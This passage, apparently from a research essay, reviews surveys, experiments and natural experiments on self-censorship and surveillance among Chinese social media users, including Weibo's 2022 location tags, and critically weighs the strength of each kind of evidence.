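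The authorities also influence which cases people hear about. The Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau publicised Li's detention in a notice reprinted as *网民公然侮辱张桂梅校长被行拘* (2026). By contrast, articles about Zhang Wenbin's detention were among those that China Digital Times found deleted in November. Police have also made examples of famous people, such as the prominent critics they detained in 2013. People who know only a few selected cases may badly misjudge their own risk. If Lin read about Zhang Wenbin before the article was deleted, a post about a poisoned river might now seem far more dangerous than one about football.

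### The 2022 survey of Weibo users

In a survey of Weibo users by Chen and colleagues, 90.4% of the 523 respondents said that they had practised self-censorship. The questionnaire began by defining the term broadly, as inspecting one's own speech, which could affect whether to say something, what to say or how to say it. That definition includes rewriting a joke to spare a friend's feelings. The researchers describe the item as a screening question. If it turned away some people who answered no, that would also make the share too high.

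The team shared the survey on WeChat and Weibo and through personal contacts. They received 1,346 responses and kept 526 complete ones, including three from people who had never used Weibo. Of these respondents, 80% were women, 70% were aged 18 to 24, and 68% were students. Nearly nine in ten used Weibo several times a day.

The Chinese platform that hosted the survey took it down after two days as politically sensitive, and the team moved it to an American platform. One researcher, who had about 3,000 followers, posted the link on Weibo and collected more than 300 responses within hours. The post also drew a lively discussion in which people complained about Weibo's censorship. Weibo suspended that researcher's account, and a week later it suspended a second researcher's account for sharing the link.

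Respondents could choose several motives for holding back:

- 61% wanted to avoid a suspended account.
- 57% wanted to get a post past the censors.
- 53% wanted to avoid deletion.
- 48% wanted to avoid a police summons.
- 43% wanted to avoid being reported or bullied by other users.

Some respondents gave other reasons, including habit, privacy, fear of conflict and not wanting acquaintances to notice them. The study gives no percentages for these. If the questionnaire listed only the five motives above and left people to write in any others, the results would understate how common habit is, because people are more likely to tick a box than to write an answer.

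The second motive in the list differs from the others because a person who writes "read" for "poison" to get past a filter changes the wording to keep the message. Chen and colleagues count this as self-censorship, even though the person is still speaking. Respondents thought satire, initials and similar-sounding words were the best ways to avoid censorship.

People held back most about current events and the pandemic, and less about humour and video games. They were also more careful when reposting than when commenting. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because a repost appears on the user's own page, much like a new post, while a comment appears under someone else's post and puts the user's account at less risk. For example, a user who sees a neighbour's photo of dead fish might comment "terrible" but not repost it to 200 followers. A researcher who measured concern by counting reposts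 would find less concern than one who counted comments.

Soon after Weibo introduced location tags, nearly half of respondents said their self-censorship had not changed much, and slightly fewer said they would censor themselves more. About 82% disliked the tags, but 57% planned to keep using Weibo. These answers reflect what people expected to do, which may differ from what they did.

### Why people say they keep quiet

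About half of the 2022 respondents named fear of the police, the motive closest to a chilling effect, but more named the wish to keep an account. That wish is also a response to a threat, the loss of the account, and it can keep people on a platform while making them careful about what they say there. The South China Morning Post's *Why some of Tencent's WeChat users are feeling locked out* describes five people who lost their accounts over what they believed was innocent speech. They were angry and worried that the government had singled them out. All five went back to WeChat with new phone numbers because their family, friends, colleagues and clients were still there.

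Habitual self-censorship is harder to detect because people may not notice it. Zhang and Barr (2020) studied censorship of Covid-19 news and argue that censorship gradually influences how ordinary people think until they regulate their own behaviour. Some participants in the 2022 survey said they had not been aware of censoring themselves, so even frank answers to the question may understate self-censorship.

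Other users think posting is pointless. In *Net Turns Cold and Spooky for Fatigued Netizens*, China Digital Times describes resignation spreading among Weibo users who encountered new injustices almost every day, could do little about them online, and saw apparent victories come to nothing. These users might post freely if posting seemed to help.

Many people may not be interested in politically sensitive information. In an experiment reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone did not lead students to seek out such information. But students who were temporarily encouraged to read it stayed interested, and their knowledge and attitudes changed. So some of the indifference comes from never having tried uncensored news. The study is about reading rather than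 speaking, but people who have not read about an event are unlikely to post about it.

Finally, some people approve of the controls and think that certain things should not be said.

These explanations would be easier to tell apart if monitoring stopped and everybody believed it had. People who feared the police or losing an account would probably speak up quickly. Those acting from habit would take longer, and those who saw no point in posting, had no interest or approved of the controls might never change. Motives also change, so someone who first kept quiet out of fear may later sincerely tell an interviewer that politics is boring.

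### When harmless posts disappear

Approval of censorship puzzles researchers because people might be expected to resent having their posts removed. In *Essays on Censorship and Public Opinion in Authoritarian Regimes*, Tony Zirui Yang (2024) attributes it to what he calls normalisation. Users would see that censorship protects officials if a platform removed only complaints about them. But if it also removes recipes, football jokes and celebrity gossip, users may assume a deleted complaint was caught by a clumsy filter or removed in routine maintenance.

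Tony Yang examined about 28 million censored social media posts. Most had nothing to do with politically threatening subjects, according to *Censoring the Small Stuff*, a summary of the version of his study published in 2025. He then ran two survey experiments in China, randomly assigning respondents to see examples of censored material that were either all political or a mix of political and non-political. Those who saw the mix expressed more support for censorship and for the regime than those who saw only political examples.

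Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than an ordinary survey. The groups should contain about the same number of frightened people, so a general habit of flattering the government cannot explain the difference between them. But people who have just learned from the examples that even harmless posts disappear may answer more cautiously, and so praise censorship more. Respondents may also welcome the removal of some non-political material, such as spam, which would mean they see a use for censorship and have not merely grown used to it.

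The experiments also measured attitudes soon after people saw the examples. In *Information Control in Autocracies*, a review of the field, Talgatova (2026) concludes that the long-term effects of information control on public opinion remain unsettled. The experiments did not test whether people who find censorship normal write less. Such people might post more freely because they feel less threatened, or keep quiet without resentment.

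In a second study, *How Citizen Reporting Makes Censorship Popular in China*, Tony Yang looked at users who help to censor others. More than half of the people he surveyed in China said they had reported content for removal, and those who had were more supportive of censorship. Since supporters might simply report more posts, he built imitation social media pages and encouraged some participants to report posts on them. These participants then expressed more support for the censorship system. Reporting a bully or a scammer may make the whole system seem to users like a public service they help to provide.

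Users' trust in a platform may also depend on how it censors them. Wenqing Cheng ran focus groups and surveyed about 780 Weibo users, according to the conference report *User Experiences of Censorship in China* (Bruns, 2026). Users who received removal notices tended to trust the platform's algorithms more, and those who trusted the algorithms supported censorship more. Users who discovered that the platform had secretly hidden their posts trusted the algorithms less. This fits Roberts's point that friction works best on people who don't notice it. But the surveys compared people at a single point in time, so trust may have come first and made the notices seem fairer.

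### Support for monitoring

Surveys have long found support for online controls in China. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* lists a 2008 report by the Pew Internet & American Life Project titled "Most Chinese say they approve of government Internet control". Political scientist Genia Kostka reported in 2019 that people in China also largely approved of social credit systems, which use records of behaviour to reward or penalise people and firms.

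Some of this support is probably sincere. The man who mocked a dead child caused public outrage, and many people who read about the case would want someone to watch for such abuse. That is little evidence of how they view political monitoring, so a better survey would have separate questions about each kind.

Dissatisfied people can support parts of the system too. In the 2022 survey, respondents who thought self-censorship necessary tended to express more support for censorship, although 80% of all respondents said self-censorship harmed their mood. Chen and colleagues suggest that people who consider self-censorship necessary deal with censorship by adjusting their own behaviour and so question the system less. It is just as possible that approving of censorship leads people to think self-censorship necessary.

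### Why these answers are weak evidence

People who volunteer for a survey on censorship differ from other users. Imagine 1,000 Weibo users, half of whom censor themselves. If 45 of the self-censors care enough to fill in a questionnaire but only five of the others do, 90% of respondents will be self-censors, although the true share is 50%. The 2022 survey may not be that far off, but it spread through the contacts of researchers who study censorship and attracted people who were angry about it. It is good evidence that many young, frequent Weibo users think about penalties before they post, but it can't reliably show how common this is among a billion people.

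Fear of answering honestly creates an error in the opposite direction. People who admit to self-censorship are also admitting that they hold opinions they think are unsafe, and saying that they fear the police is a criticism of the police. The most frightened people may deny that they are afraid, or never open the survey link. Some participants in the 2022 survey refused even to name their province, because the new location tags had made them feel less safe. Bruns notes that Cheng's respondents may also have censored their answers, which matters especially when they say they support censorship. Since nobody knows how large either error is, we can't assume that the two cancel out.

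People also have trouble remembering the events that such surveys ask about. *Silence and Noise* (2026), a study of social media users in the United States, points out that self-censorship often means not doing something, which researchers cannot observe directly. Lin may remember deleting three angry sentences but not the twenty evenings when writing about the river never came to mind. The study recommends combining people's own accounts with data on their behavior.

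Survey companies in China can also refuse questions, as the 2022 team discovered, and anyone who distributes a survey through a Chinese platform must register with a real identity. Researchers who want to finish a study may therefore ask something milder, such as whether people support a "clean" internet. Surveys of approval may be easier to complete than surveys of fear, even if both feelings are equally common.

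## Experiments that remind people they are being watched

About half of the Weibo users in the 2022 survey said they held back to avoid a police summons, but people can be wrong about their own reasons. Experiments avoid this problem by reminding a random group of participants about surveillance and comparing their answers with those of the rest.

The experiments in China described here mostly measure feelings, opinions and what people say they would do. An experiment in Kazakhstan comes closer to recording self-censorship as it happens, and one in Switzerland followed the same people for six weeks.

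### A dispute over dormitories

Xu's *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* compares digital surveillance with human informers in an experiment on 539 students at two universities in northern and western China. In March 2019, assistants asked students in dining halls and on campus roads to take an anonymous survey. About half agreed, and each received five yuan. They answered on paper because questions about online surveillance might make people more cautious in an online survey.

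All the students read the same story. Their university orders everyone in a new dormitory to move to an old, run-down one at the same rent. The students can complain to the Ministry of Education through its online mailbox, and the more of them who do so, the better their chances. If the university finds out who took part, it may interrogate them or put a demerit on their records. The story then had one of three endings:

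- **No surveillance:** the mailbox is anonymous, so the university does not know who complains.
- **Digital surveillance:** the university can identify the complainers by monitoring students' online activity through its servers.
- **In-person surveillance:** the university has promised benefits to some students in the building, who will secretly report names.

The main results come from 353 students who answered the questions both before and after reading the ending. The table shows how much more answers changed among students who read a different ending than among those who read that nobody was watching. To see whether luck could explain a difference, Xu had a computer reshuffle the students among the groups 1,000 times. The percentages in brackets show how often a difference at least as large appeared.

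| What students rated (scale) | Digital surveillance | In-person surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to file a complaint (1–4) | −0.28 (0.2%) | −0.12 (28%) |
| Willingness to voice discontent online (1–4) | −0.16 (9%) | −0.14 (24%) |
| Willingness to voice it to fellow students (1–4) | +0.04 (71%) | −0.18 (24%) |
| Guess at the share of others who would complain | −16 points (under 0.1%) | −18 points (under 0.1%) |
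| Trust in students in the same building (0–10) | −0.6 (under 0.1%) | −1.4 (under 0.1%) |
| Approval of the university (0–10) | −0.3 (12%) | −1.4 (under 0.1%) |

Digital surveillance clearly made students less willing to complain. Their average answer fell by 0.28 on a four-point scale, as if 28 students in 100 had moved down one step. The effect on speaking out online was about half as large and less certain. It was statistically significant at the 5% level in Xu's main analysis but not in the reshuffling test.

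Xu concludes that digital surveillance deters people as effectively as informers do. The evidence that informers deterred anyone is weaker, since chance could easily explain the small drop in willingness to complain. Students may also have thought they could hide an online complaint from a neighbour but not from the university's servers.

Informers did much more damage to trust, but the story made that result almost inevitable, because students read that some of their neighbours had informed on them and were then asked how far they trusted their neighbours. The fall in approval of the university is more revealing, because the university treated students equally badly over housing in every version. Xu argues that people object less to digital surveillance because they don't sense another person intruding. If so, a government can expand it without causing much anger and still deter people.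 However, the informers in the story also took bribes, which may have angered students more than the watching did. The digital version also doesn't specify whether software or staff would read the traffic, so the experiment doesn't test AI in particular.

Students who read about surveillance expected far fewer others to complain. A further analysis suggests that this was the main reason they were less willing to complain themselves. This part of the evidence is weaker, because Xu assigned the endings at random but not the students' guesses about others. A frightened student may simply assume that everyone else is frightened too. In Kuran's example of the ten people, one slightly bolder person set off a chain of objections. Surveillance can have the opposite effect, silencing people who aren't personally afraid but don't want to object alone.

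Xu also expects surveillance to deter the general population more than students, who are unusually active in politics. But it could deter students more, because someone who would never have filed a complaint can't be deterred from filing one.

### Learning how digital control works

In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka studied how people feel about digital control and whether they support it. They ran an online survey of 4,507 people in mainland China in June and July 2023. The sample matched the country's population in age, gender and region but overrepresented educated city dwellers.

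Each participant read one of nine versions of a story about the ordinary life of Xiao Zhang, an invented character. One version mentioned neither surveillance nor censorship, and the others included one or both. In the versions with surveillance, Xiao Zhang learns either that the authorities record Xiao Zhang's payments, trips and chats, or that cameras film everyone in public places. In the versions with censorship, either Xiao Zhang's posts vanish or websites and accounts that Xiao Zhang used to read become unavailable. Participants then rated how strongly they would feel each of ten emotions in Xiao Zhang's place.

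All eight versions with digital control reduced positive feelings, measured by an index of happiness and security. The drop ranged from 0.28 for the public cameras to 0.55 when the authorities recorded Xiao Zhang's own data and Xiao Zhang's own posts vanished. Negative feelings rose clearly in only three versions, by 0.32 to 0.48, and in all three the authorities recorded Xiao Zhang's own data. The indices aren't on the original five-point scale, so the numbers are better for comparing the versions than for judging how upset people were.

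The leading negative emotions in most versions were helplessness, disgust and anger. Fear was on the list but not among the top three. A chilling effect depends on fear, while anger can lead people to speak up. The participants also did not say whether they would post less in Xiao Zhang's place, so the experiment is poor evidence of a chilling effect.

This experiment is better evidence about approval. Participants rated how far they understood, accepted, were satisfied with and supported the digital control in the story. They then rated the government's real digital policies in the same way, but not the government as a whole. Adding up four five-point ratings would give a scale from 4 to 20. Compared with the version without digital control, the version in which the authorities recorded Xiao Zhang's own data lowered the rating by 0.72 for the story (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.03)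 and by 0.41 for real policies (0.14 to 0.68). These intervals show the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Most other versions had no clear effect on ratings of real policies.

Guo and Kostka offer two explanations for the weaker effect on real policies. People may have hidden their true opinions when asked directly about the government, or they may justify the real system to themselves because they have to live with it. Ratings of real policies were also on average 4.9% more favourable than ratings of the story, which Guo and Kostka interpret as a sign of moderate self-censorship. But participants could have answered both questions honestly if they thought Xiao Zhang was worse off than they were.

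Before the survey, Guo and Kostka held 50 interviews with 64 people in ten cities. People often cared little about cameras in the street, and one said "only criminals will mind" them. They were much more upset about monitoring of their own conversations, and one was disgusted that WeChat monitored private chats. Another had been furious about censorship at first, but the anger had faded. Someone like this would look calm in a survey taken years later.

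Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, found a similar loss of support in two online experiments in China in March and April 2023, each with more than 1,000 participants. Everyone read about the benefits of surveillance. Some also read that the state uses it to monitor the whole population, to repress dissidents, or both. This information reduced support for every kind of surveillance in the study, especially the more intrusive kinds. People largely accepted cameras in public places and housing compounds, but support fell sharply for tracking a phone's location or monitoring what its owner does on it.

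Police in one southern city told Chen and Zhan in 2022 that they could get phone location data with city-level approval but needed approval from a provincial command centre to get WeChat data. They preferred location data because it was convenient and accurate. People who worry mainly about their messages may therefore underestimate how easily police can see where they have been.

These results suggest that some people who say in ordinary surveys that they approve of monitoring would answer differently if the question mentioned their own chats. Their first answer can still be sincere, because people can support a policy without having considered its other uses.

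### A reminder in Kazakhstan

The closest test of whether reminding people they are being watched makes them withhold opinions was done in Kazakhstan, not China. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people there online in November 2023. Kazakhstan's authoritarian government censors websites, monitors social media and requires people to register their SIM cards with an ID. Mass protests in January 2022 ended in hundreds of deaths and thousands of arrests.

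Before the political questions, one group read that the government might be able to access information about their online activity. A second group read that encryption would keep their answers confidential, and a third saw only the standard instructions. All three groups then said whether each of the following was justified:

- taking part in protests for political change
- helping Russia avoid Western sanctions
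- Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which half the participants saw described as a "Special Military Operation"
- working more than 50 hours a week, a harmless question included for comparison

People could also choose "prefer not to answer", and about three in ten did so on each political question without a reminder. The reminder raised that share by 3.3 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 5.1 points. The calculation appears to treat each person's three answers as coming from three different people, so the true interval is probably wider. The reminder had no effect on the question about working hours, which suggests it did not just make people impatient with the survey.

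Most of the effect came from the question about protests, where refusals rose from 28.6% to 32.5%. The effect on the sanctions question could be due to chance, and the evidence for the invasion question was borderline. The reminder may therefore have made people wary mainly of discussing protests, over which their own government had recently arrested people. The results don't show that it made them wary of politics in general.

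A rise in refusals doesn't necessarily change the opinions a survey reports. Among people who gave an opinion on protests, about 45% without the reminder and 44% with it said protests could be justified. The share who called the invasion justified rose from about 37% to 40%, because more of its opponents chose not to answer. That rise may be due to chance, but it illustrates how a policy can look more popular in a survey even when nobody has changed their mind or lied.

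The promise of privacy changed refusals by 0.3 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Karpa suggests that people may react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it, and concludes that privacy technology is no solution to growing surveillance. That conclusion goes too far, because the experiment tested a few lines of text, not a tool that people had used and come to trust. Participants may not have believed the promise, or it may have reminded some of them that answering could be risky.

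The reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media, but by only 0.9 points among those who relied on domestic sources. The increase was 3.9 points among people with higher education and 2.2 points among those without, a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

Karpa argues that people who follow foreign media know better which subjects are dangerous. Adjusted for differences such as age and education, their refusal rate was also about 12 points lower than that of people who used only domestic media. The domestic-only group may therefore have reacted less because many of its cautious members were already refusing to answer. Karpa acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

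We should be careful about applying the 3.3 points to China. Karpa cites the World Values Survey, in which 61% of people in China said the government should have the right to monitor emails and other online communication, compared with 32% in Kazakhstan. People who approve of monitoring might be less troubled by a reminder, but respondents might also have said they approve because they were afraid.

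### Six weeks of news in Switzerland

In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues tested much milder reminders in a democracy, following 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland for six weeks in September and October 2023. "Dataveillance" is the constant, automated collection and analysis of the traces people leave online, by companies as well as states.

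Every three days, participants received a notification and a short news article on a sensitive topic such as health apps or online dating. Each article had two versions, and participants had a 70% chance of being randomly assigned the one about the collection of personal data. For example, one version of an article described new abortion bans in American states, while the data-collection version described women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared the data could be used against them. The researchers told participants that the study was about online news, and compared each person's answers after the two kinds of article.

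The articles about data collection made people slightly less comfortable with three activities:

- **Sharing an opinion online:** comfort fell by 0.17 on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.21.
- **Searching for information on the topic:** the odds that people felt comfortable and pasted in a link they had found fell by 13%, with an interval of 5% to 21%.
- **Disclosing personal information:** the odds of answering a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against Covid-19, fell by 23%, with an interval of 7% to 36%.

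To put the second figure in perspective, if 60 people in 100 would otherwise have searched, about 57 would still do so.

The articles barely changed how closely watched people felt. On a five-point scale, the average was 3.69 after an ordinary article and 3.77 after one about data collection, and the researchers' more careful estimate of the difference was 0.04. Comfort with sharing opinions fell by more than that, so the articles may also have worked in another way, perhaps by making the topics seem more sensitive. The researchers left out two of the 19 topics because the articles on them had not made people feel more watched, which may make the results look slightly stronger.

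People who happened to receive more of the articles about data collection were less comfortable searching for information overall, but not clearly less comfortable sharing opinions or personal details. This suggests most of the effect was temporary. A few people became more comfortable after reading about data collection, perhaps because they resented the threat to their freedom.

Afterwards, 33 participants discussed their results in focus groups. Some thought they held back less in the study than in daily life because they trusted the university that ran it. The experiment may therefore underestimate how much people hold back, although this evidence relies on participants' judgement of their own behaviour. Festic and colleagues warn against applying the results to other political systems. Their participants were thinking about data collection in a country where people have much less reason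 than in China to expect a police summons for an opinion.

### When the control group already feels watched

A small effect in these experiments could mean that surveillance hardly matters or that it has already silenced many people. Suppose that 100 people in each of two towns would complain about a polluted river if nobody were watching. In the first town, people rarely think about surveillance, so all 100 still plan to complain. In the second, 40 have already decided to keep quiet. If a reminder silences three more people in each town, an experiment will find the same small effect in both, even though fear has silenced 43 people in the second town and only three in the first.

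Experiments that only add a reminder measure the extra fear it causes, not the total effect of surveillance. If everyone is already as cautious as they can be, the reminder has no effect, and a researcher would get the same result in a place where nobody cared about surveillance.

The Swiss participants already felt quite closely watched after reading an ordinary article, and Festic and colleagues say they measured only the added effect of being reminded. This problem may well be greater in China, where online accounts require a real identity and many people know of posts that disappeared. The University of Southern California's Dornsife college reports that many survey respondents in China worry about government surveillance even when researchers use list experiments to hide their individual answers.

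An experiment can get closer to the total effect by reducing fear in the control group. Xu tried this by telling the control group that the university did not know who complained. This compared being watched with being safe, but only in an imaginary dispute and only for students who believed the text. Karpa's promise of privacy had a similar purpose. If people believed the promise and still refused to answer as often, that would suggest they had other reasons for refusing, such as having no opinion, but we don't know whether they believed it.

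Experiments that remind people of surveillance can also overstate its effect on everyday behaviour. Participants answer questions a minute after reading about surveillance, while people using Weibo may not think about it for days. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (2025), Chen and Zhan argue that surveillance leads people to regulate their own behaviour, but that this effect weakens as they get used to being watched and revise their estimate of the risk.

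People who are used to surveillance may still keep quiet out of habit. In that case, reminding them that they are being watched might have little effect, even though surveillance caused their silence.

### What researchers can test

Xu's students said whether they would file a complaint, but they didn't have to file one. Some might lose their nerve when the form asked for their details, and others might become bolder once their roommates had signed. The Swiss study came closer to real behaviour because people had to find a link or answer a personal question, though nobody had to publish an opinion. In Kazakhstan, people did withhold answers, but from a survey rather than from their friends or followers, so Karpa's experiment is more useful for judging surveys than for judging social media.

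In *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, Fisman, Li and Miao (2025) used a more demanding measure in China, people's willingness to send the government feedback on a proposed Public Security Law. Nationalist videos supporting the law reduced willingness to send critical feedback by 4.8 percentage points, from a baseline of about 11%. Videos critical of the law raised it by 6.6 points. The experiment did not remind people of surveillance, so it is not evidence of a chilling effect. It shows that people can become less willing to criticise a policy after watching a few videos in its favour, perhaps because the videos persuaded them. Fear may therefore explain only part of the drop in criticism after a campaign that combines propaganda with arrests.

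A stronger experiment on surveillance would send warnings to a random half of a group of Weibo users and count what everyone posted over the next month. But a convincing warning would have to appear to come from the police or the platform, and it would frighten people who hadn't agreed to take part. Researchers can ask people to imagine such threats, as in a survey experiment about critics charged with non-political crimes, but they can't ethically make them.

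Xu chose a dispute with a university partly to protect the students and the assistants. The questionnaire did not mention government surveillance or any politically sensitive issue, and it described an online complaint rather than a street protest because saying you would join a protest is riskier. These choices probably made the answers more honest, but they also moved the experiment further from the behaviour that people in China have most reason to fear engaging in. Researchers have to consider their own safety too, and *Navigating through the Fog* (2026), by scholars who study digital surveillance and censorship in China, calls for emotional support for colleagues who encounter surveillance and restrictions.

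Measuring the total effect of surveillance is harder to justify ethically than measuring the effect of a reminder. A reminder may lead someone to write a few posts fewer. To find out what people would say if they felt safe, a researcher would have to convince them that nobody was watching, and someone who believed this might write something that led to a police summons.

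## Studies of speech before and after a change in monitoring

Researchers can't ethically frighten Weibo users, but governments and platforms sometimes change the rules for everyone at once. These changes create natural experiments, in which researchers can compare what people did before and after without asking anyone to imagine a threat. The drawback is that other events around the same time can also affect the comparison.

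### Location tags on Weibo

At 11:44 a.m. on 28 April 2022, Weibo announced that it would show the location of everyone who posted or commented. The tags appeared at noon. *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025) uses comments that Yang and Xu had been recording since 18 April for a different project.

Leo Yang Yang of Hong Kong Baptist University and Yiqing Xu of Stanford followed 165 accounts run by news media and government bodies, which had 12.7 million followers on average. Their software checked for new posts every five minutes and saved each one with the comments on its first page, up to 20 at a time. It rechecked each post every five minutes for a day and then daily for ten more days. These checks caught many comments before censors could remove them, but missed those that a filter blocked before publication. By 9 May, the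 researchers had collected about 94,000 posts.

For about 12 hours after the change, Weibo mistakenly showed location tags on old comments too. This helped the researchers by revealing where people had been writing from before their locations were public.

Yang and Xu called a post international if it mentioned a foreign country or region and local if it named one of China's 31 provinces. They fitted one trend line to the posts before noon and another to those after, and took the gap between the lines at noon as the effect of the tags. This works if comments would otherwise have followed the earlier trend and nobody changed their behaviour in advance. People had only 16 minutes to make such a change.

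| First-page comments per post | Just before noon | Just after noon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users abroad, on international posts | 0.41 | 0.78 | +90% |
| All users in China, on local posts | 8.21 | 0.42 | −95% |
| Users in other provinces, on local posts | 6.10 | 0.42 | −93% |
| Users in the same province, on local posts | 1.85 | 0.15 | −92% |

The rows don't add up exactly because the researchers fitted separate lines for each group.

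Officials and state media had presented the tags as a way to expose people abroad who posed as locals. But comments from abroad on international posts almost doubled before returning to their earlier level. Users abroad also commented more on the war in Ukraine, even though more of the replies insulted them for where they lived.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that the tags failed to deter people. Weibo had been trialling them since 17 March, a month before the recording began, on users who discussed the war, so those who were easily deterred may already have left. In *Privacy cynicism and diminishing utility of state surveillance*, Zhu (2024) examined 600,000 posts and 24 million comments and found that Weibo had tagged users with different political views to different degrees during the trial. The people still commenting in late April may therefore have been an unusual group.

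Among users in China, the drop was concentrated under local posts. Changes by the accounts don't explain the drop, because they didn't publish fewer local posts or fewer stories about bad news, and about the same share screened comments before showing them.

The drop may have been less sudden than it appears in the table. The main estimate is a fall of 7.8 comments per local post (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 9.9), and it gives most weight to posts from the day or so on either side of noon. When Yang and Xu used a window of only eight hours, they found a fall of 0.9, which could be due to chance. The fall may be smaller in that window because posts attract most of their comments in the first four hours, so a post published at 10 a.m. collected comments both with and without tags. People may also have taken a day to react.

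The researchers also tested false dates for the tags' arrival. When they used a date one day early, comments on local posts seemed to rise by 1.9, more than chance would usually produce. Comments evidently vary from day to day for other reasons, but this rise was much smaller than the fall measured with the real date.

### Hostile strangers or fear of the state

Yang and Xu attribute the silence mainly to other users. They used a language model to find regional insults in replies, and the share of replies containing them rose by about 3.5 percentage points after the tags appeared. The rise came mostly from locals attacking outsiders. Under one post about shrinking cities in the north-east, a user in Fujian province said that the mafia was everywhere. Users elsewhere replied by insulting people from Fujian, and one in Shanghai asked whether the monkeys in Fujian had come down from the trees.

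Yang and Xu argue that if people had feared the state, they would have been most careful when commenting on their own province, where officials could most easily identify and punish them. Instead, people withdrew most from discussions about other provinces. *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*, a summary of the study by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, states flatly that peer pressure, not direct state repression, caused the decline.

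The size of the fall doesn't support that conclusion, because comments by outsiders fell by 93% and comments by locals by 92%. Outsiders account for more of the lost comments only because they had written more to begin with. The argument therefore depends on two other findings, that locals came back faster and that people kept commenting on national and international news.

A rough check casts some doubt on the difference in recovery. Over the whole three weeks, local posts averaged 5.6 comments from outsiders and 1.7 from locals, or 91% and 92% of their levels just before noon. If outsiders had stayed away while locals returned, the outsiders' average should have fallen by a larger percentage than the locals'. The check is rough because comments just before noon may not have been typical of the previous ten days. The study's averages for separate groups also add up to more than its average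 for everyone, so it may have counted them differently.

The steady number of comments on other subjects is better evidence against fear of punishment, because people who had suddenly become afraid of the police would probably also say less about national politics. However, the estimate for national news is imprecise, and the data fit anything from a fall of almost three comments per post to no change. Under posts about domestic affairs, comments fell about as much for entertainment and business as for politics, and about as much for good news as for bad, which also doesn't look like fear of punishment.

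Real-name registration also supports Yang and Xu's explanation, because the police could already find out who was behind an account, so the tags mainly gave new information to strangers. But a tag can also remind people that somebody is watching, and in Kazakhstan a reminder made some people withhold answers. Someone in one province might also fear the police of another, since officers do travel to detain people, as they did in Wu's case.

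Fear of other users is also hard to separate from fear of the state, because an angry stranger can report a comment to the platform or the police. The 2022 survey of Weibo users treated being reported and being bullied as a single motive, so it didn't separate the two fears.

If comments really collapsed at noon, people must have expected hostile replies, because they had not yet had time to receive many. A gradual fall over the first day would fit Yang and Xu's explanation better, since users would have seen what happened to others. Hostility between provinces is more likely to be the main cause, but the study can't rule out that fear of the state also contributed.

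### The same tags in other data

Yu and Margolin (2024), in *Topic territoriality and the cost of civility*, found a similar pattern in 112,278 conversational turns on Weibo. After the tags appeared, people spoke more about topics in which they had a local stake and less about those that belonged to others. Language became more civil overall, but clashes between locals and outsiders became more toxic. Outsiders often faced this hostility, so some may have decided that commenting wasn't worth the trouble.

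In *Location, Location, Reaction*, Li, Xu and Guo (2026) give more reason to suspect that the state also mattered. They compared more than 160,000 comments from before and after the change and found that negative sentiment fell under government accounts but rose under other accounts, especially in reposts. Yang and Xu followed only government and media accounts, so they would have missed much of this increase. Fear of hostile strangers alone would not obviously explain why people became less negative on government pages and more negative elsewhere.

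The rise is hard to interpret, though, because an insult aimed at another province is negative but doesn't criticize the government. The University of Rhode Island's *Professor Xu examines the effects of mandatory IP disclosure on online criticism* describes the result as criticism moving to less monitored spaces. Researchers would have to follow the same people from one space to another to establish that, because some users may have gone quiet while others became angrier.

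Suppose Lin used to complain about the river under the county government's posts and now does so only when reposting a neighbour's photo. Lin is as critical as before, and may even be blunter, but a researcher who reads only the comments on official accounts will conclude that the tags silenced Lin.

Some people objected to the location tags on privacy grounds. China Digital Times reported that a student at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University sued Weibo for showing her location without her permission. Users with this concern might stop commenting even if they feared neither the police nor other users.

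People were also poor at predicting the effect. In the 2022 survey, conducted soon after the tags arrived, nearly half of respondents said their self-censorship had hardly changed. Yet Yang and Xu's main estimate is that comments on local posts had fallen by about 95%. Both results can be true, because someone who stops commenting on other provinces to avoid a quarrel may not think of it as self-censorship.

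### Real names

Real-name registration is harder to study than location tags because companies introduced it at different times and enforced it in different ways, so users did not all lose their anonymity at once. Comparing registered users with unregistered ones doesn't solve the problem if people could choose whether to register. Those who registered may already have been more polite or less interested in politics, and a researcher could mistake this difference for an effect of the rule.

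In October 2023, Weibo began to require influential users to display their real names publicly. Global Voices' *New policy requires Chinese influencers to display their personal information on Weibo* (2023) quotes a supporter who argued that the platforms and the government already knew who these users were, and that the new rule stopped them from hiding from other users. A patriotic blogger with more than 2 million followers considered closing the account, worried that people who disliked a post would phone the blogger's employer to complain and put the blogger's regular job at risk.

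This is one person's reaction, and considering closing an account is different from closing it. But it illustrates why public names may silence people whom registration alone did not. The blogger supported the government but feared other users. A study of the rule could compare accounts just above the follower threshold with accounts just below it, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. Some users might shed followers to stay below the threshold, so researchers would have to check for that.

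The network ID is voluntary, so it poses the same problem as early registration. Someone who signs up for convenience and then posts less may have become busier. If a large platform made the ID compulsory on a known date, researchers could compare posts before and after, as they did with the tags. But users who already had a registered phone number would be giving the police little new information, so even a well-designed study might find no effect.

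### Surveillance pilots and compliance

Yang and Xu could measure only the first days after a change. Chen and Zhan looked at a longer period in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* They combined fieldwork with data from two national social surveys that happened to coincide with two pilot surveillance projects in China. The surveys were not designed to study the pilots, so respondents had no particular reason to connect their answers with surveillance.

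In one study, new surveillance significantly increased compliance with the regime. The effect later diminished, and reinforcing the surveillance did not restore it. This fits the study's argument that people get used to being watched.

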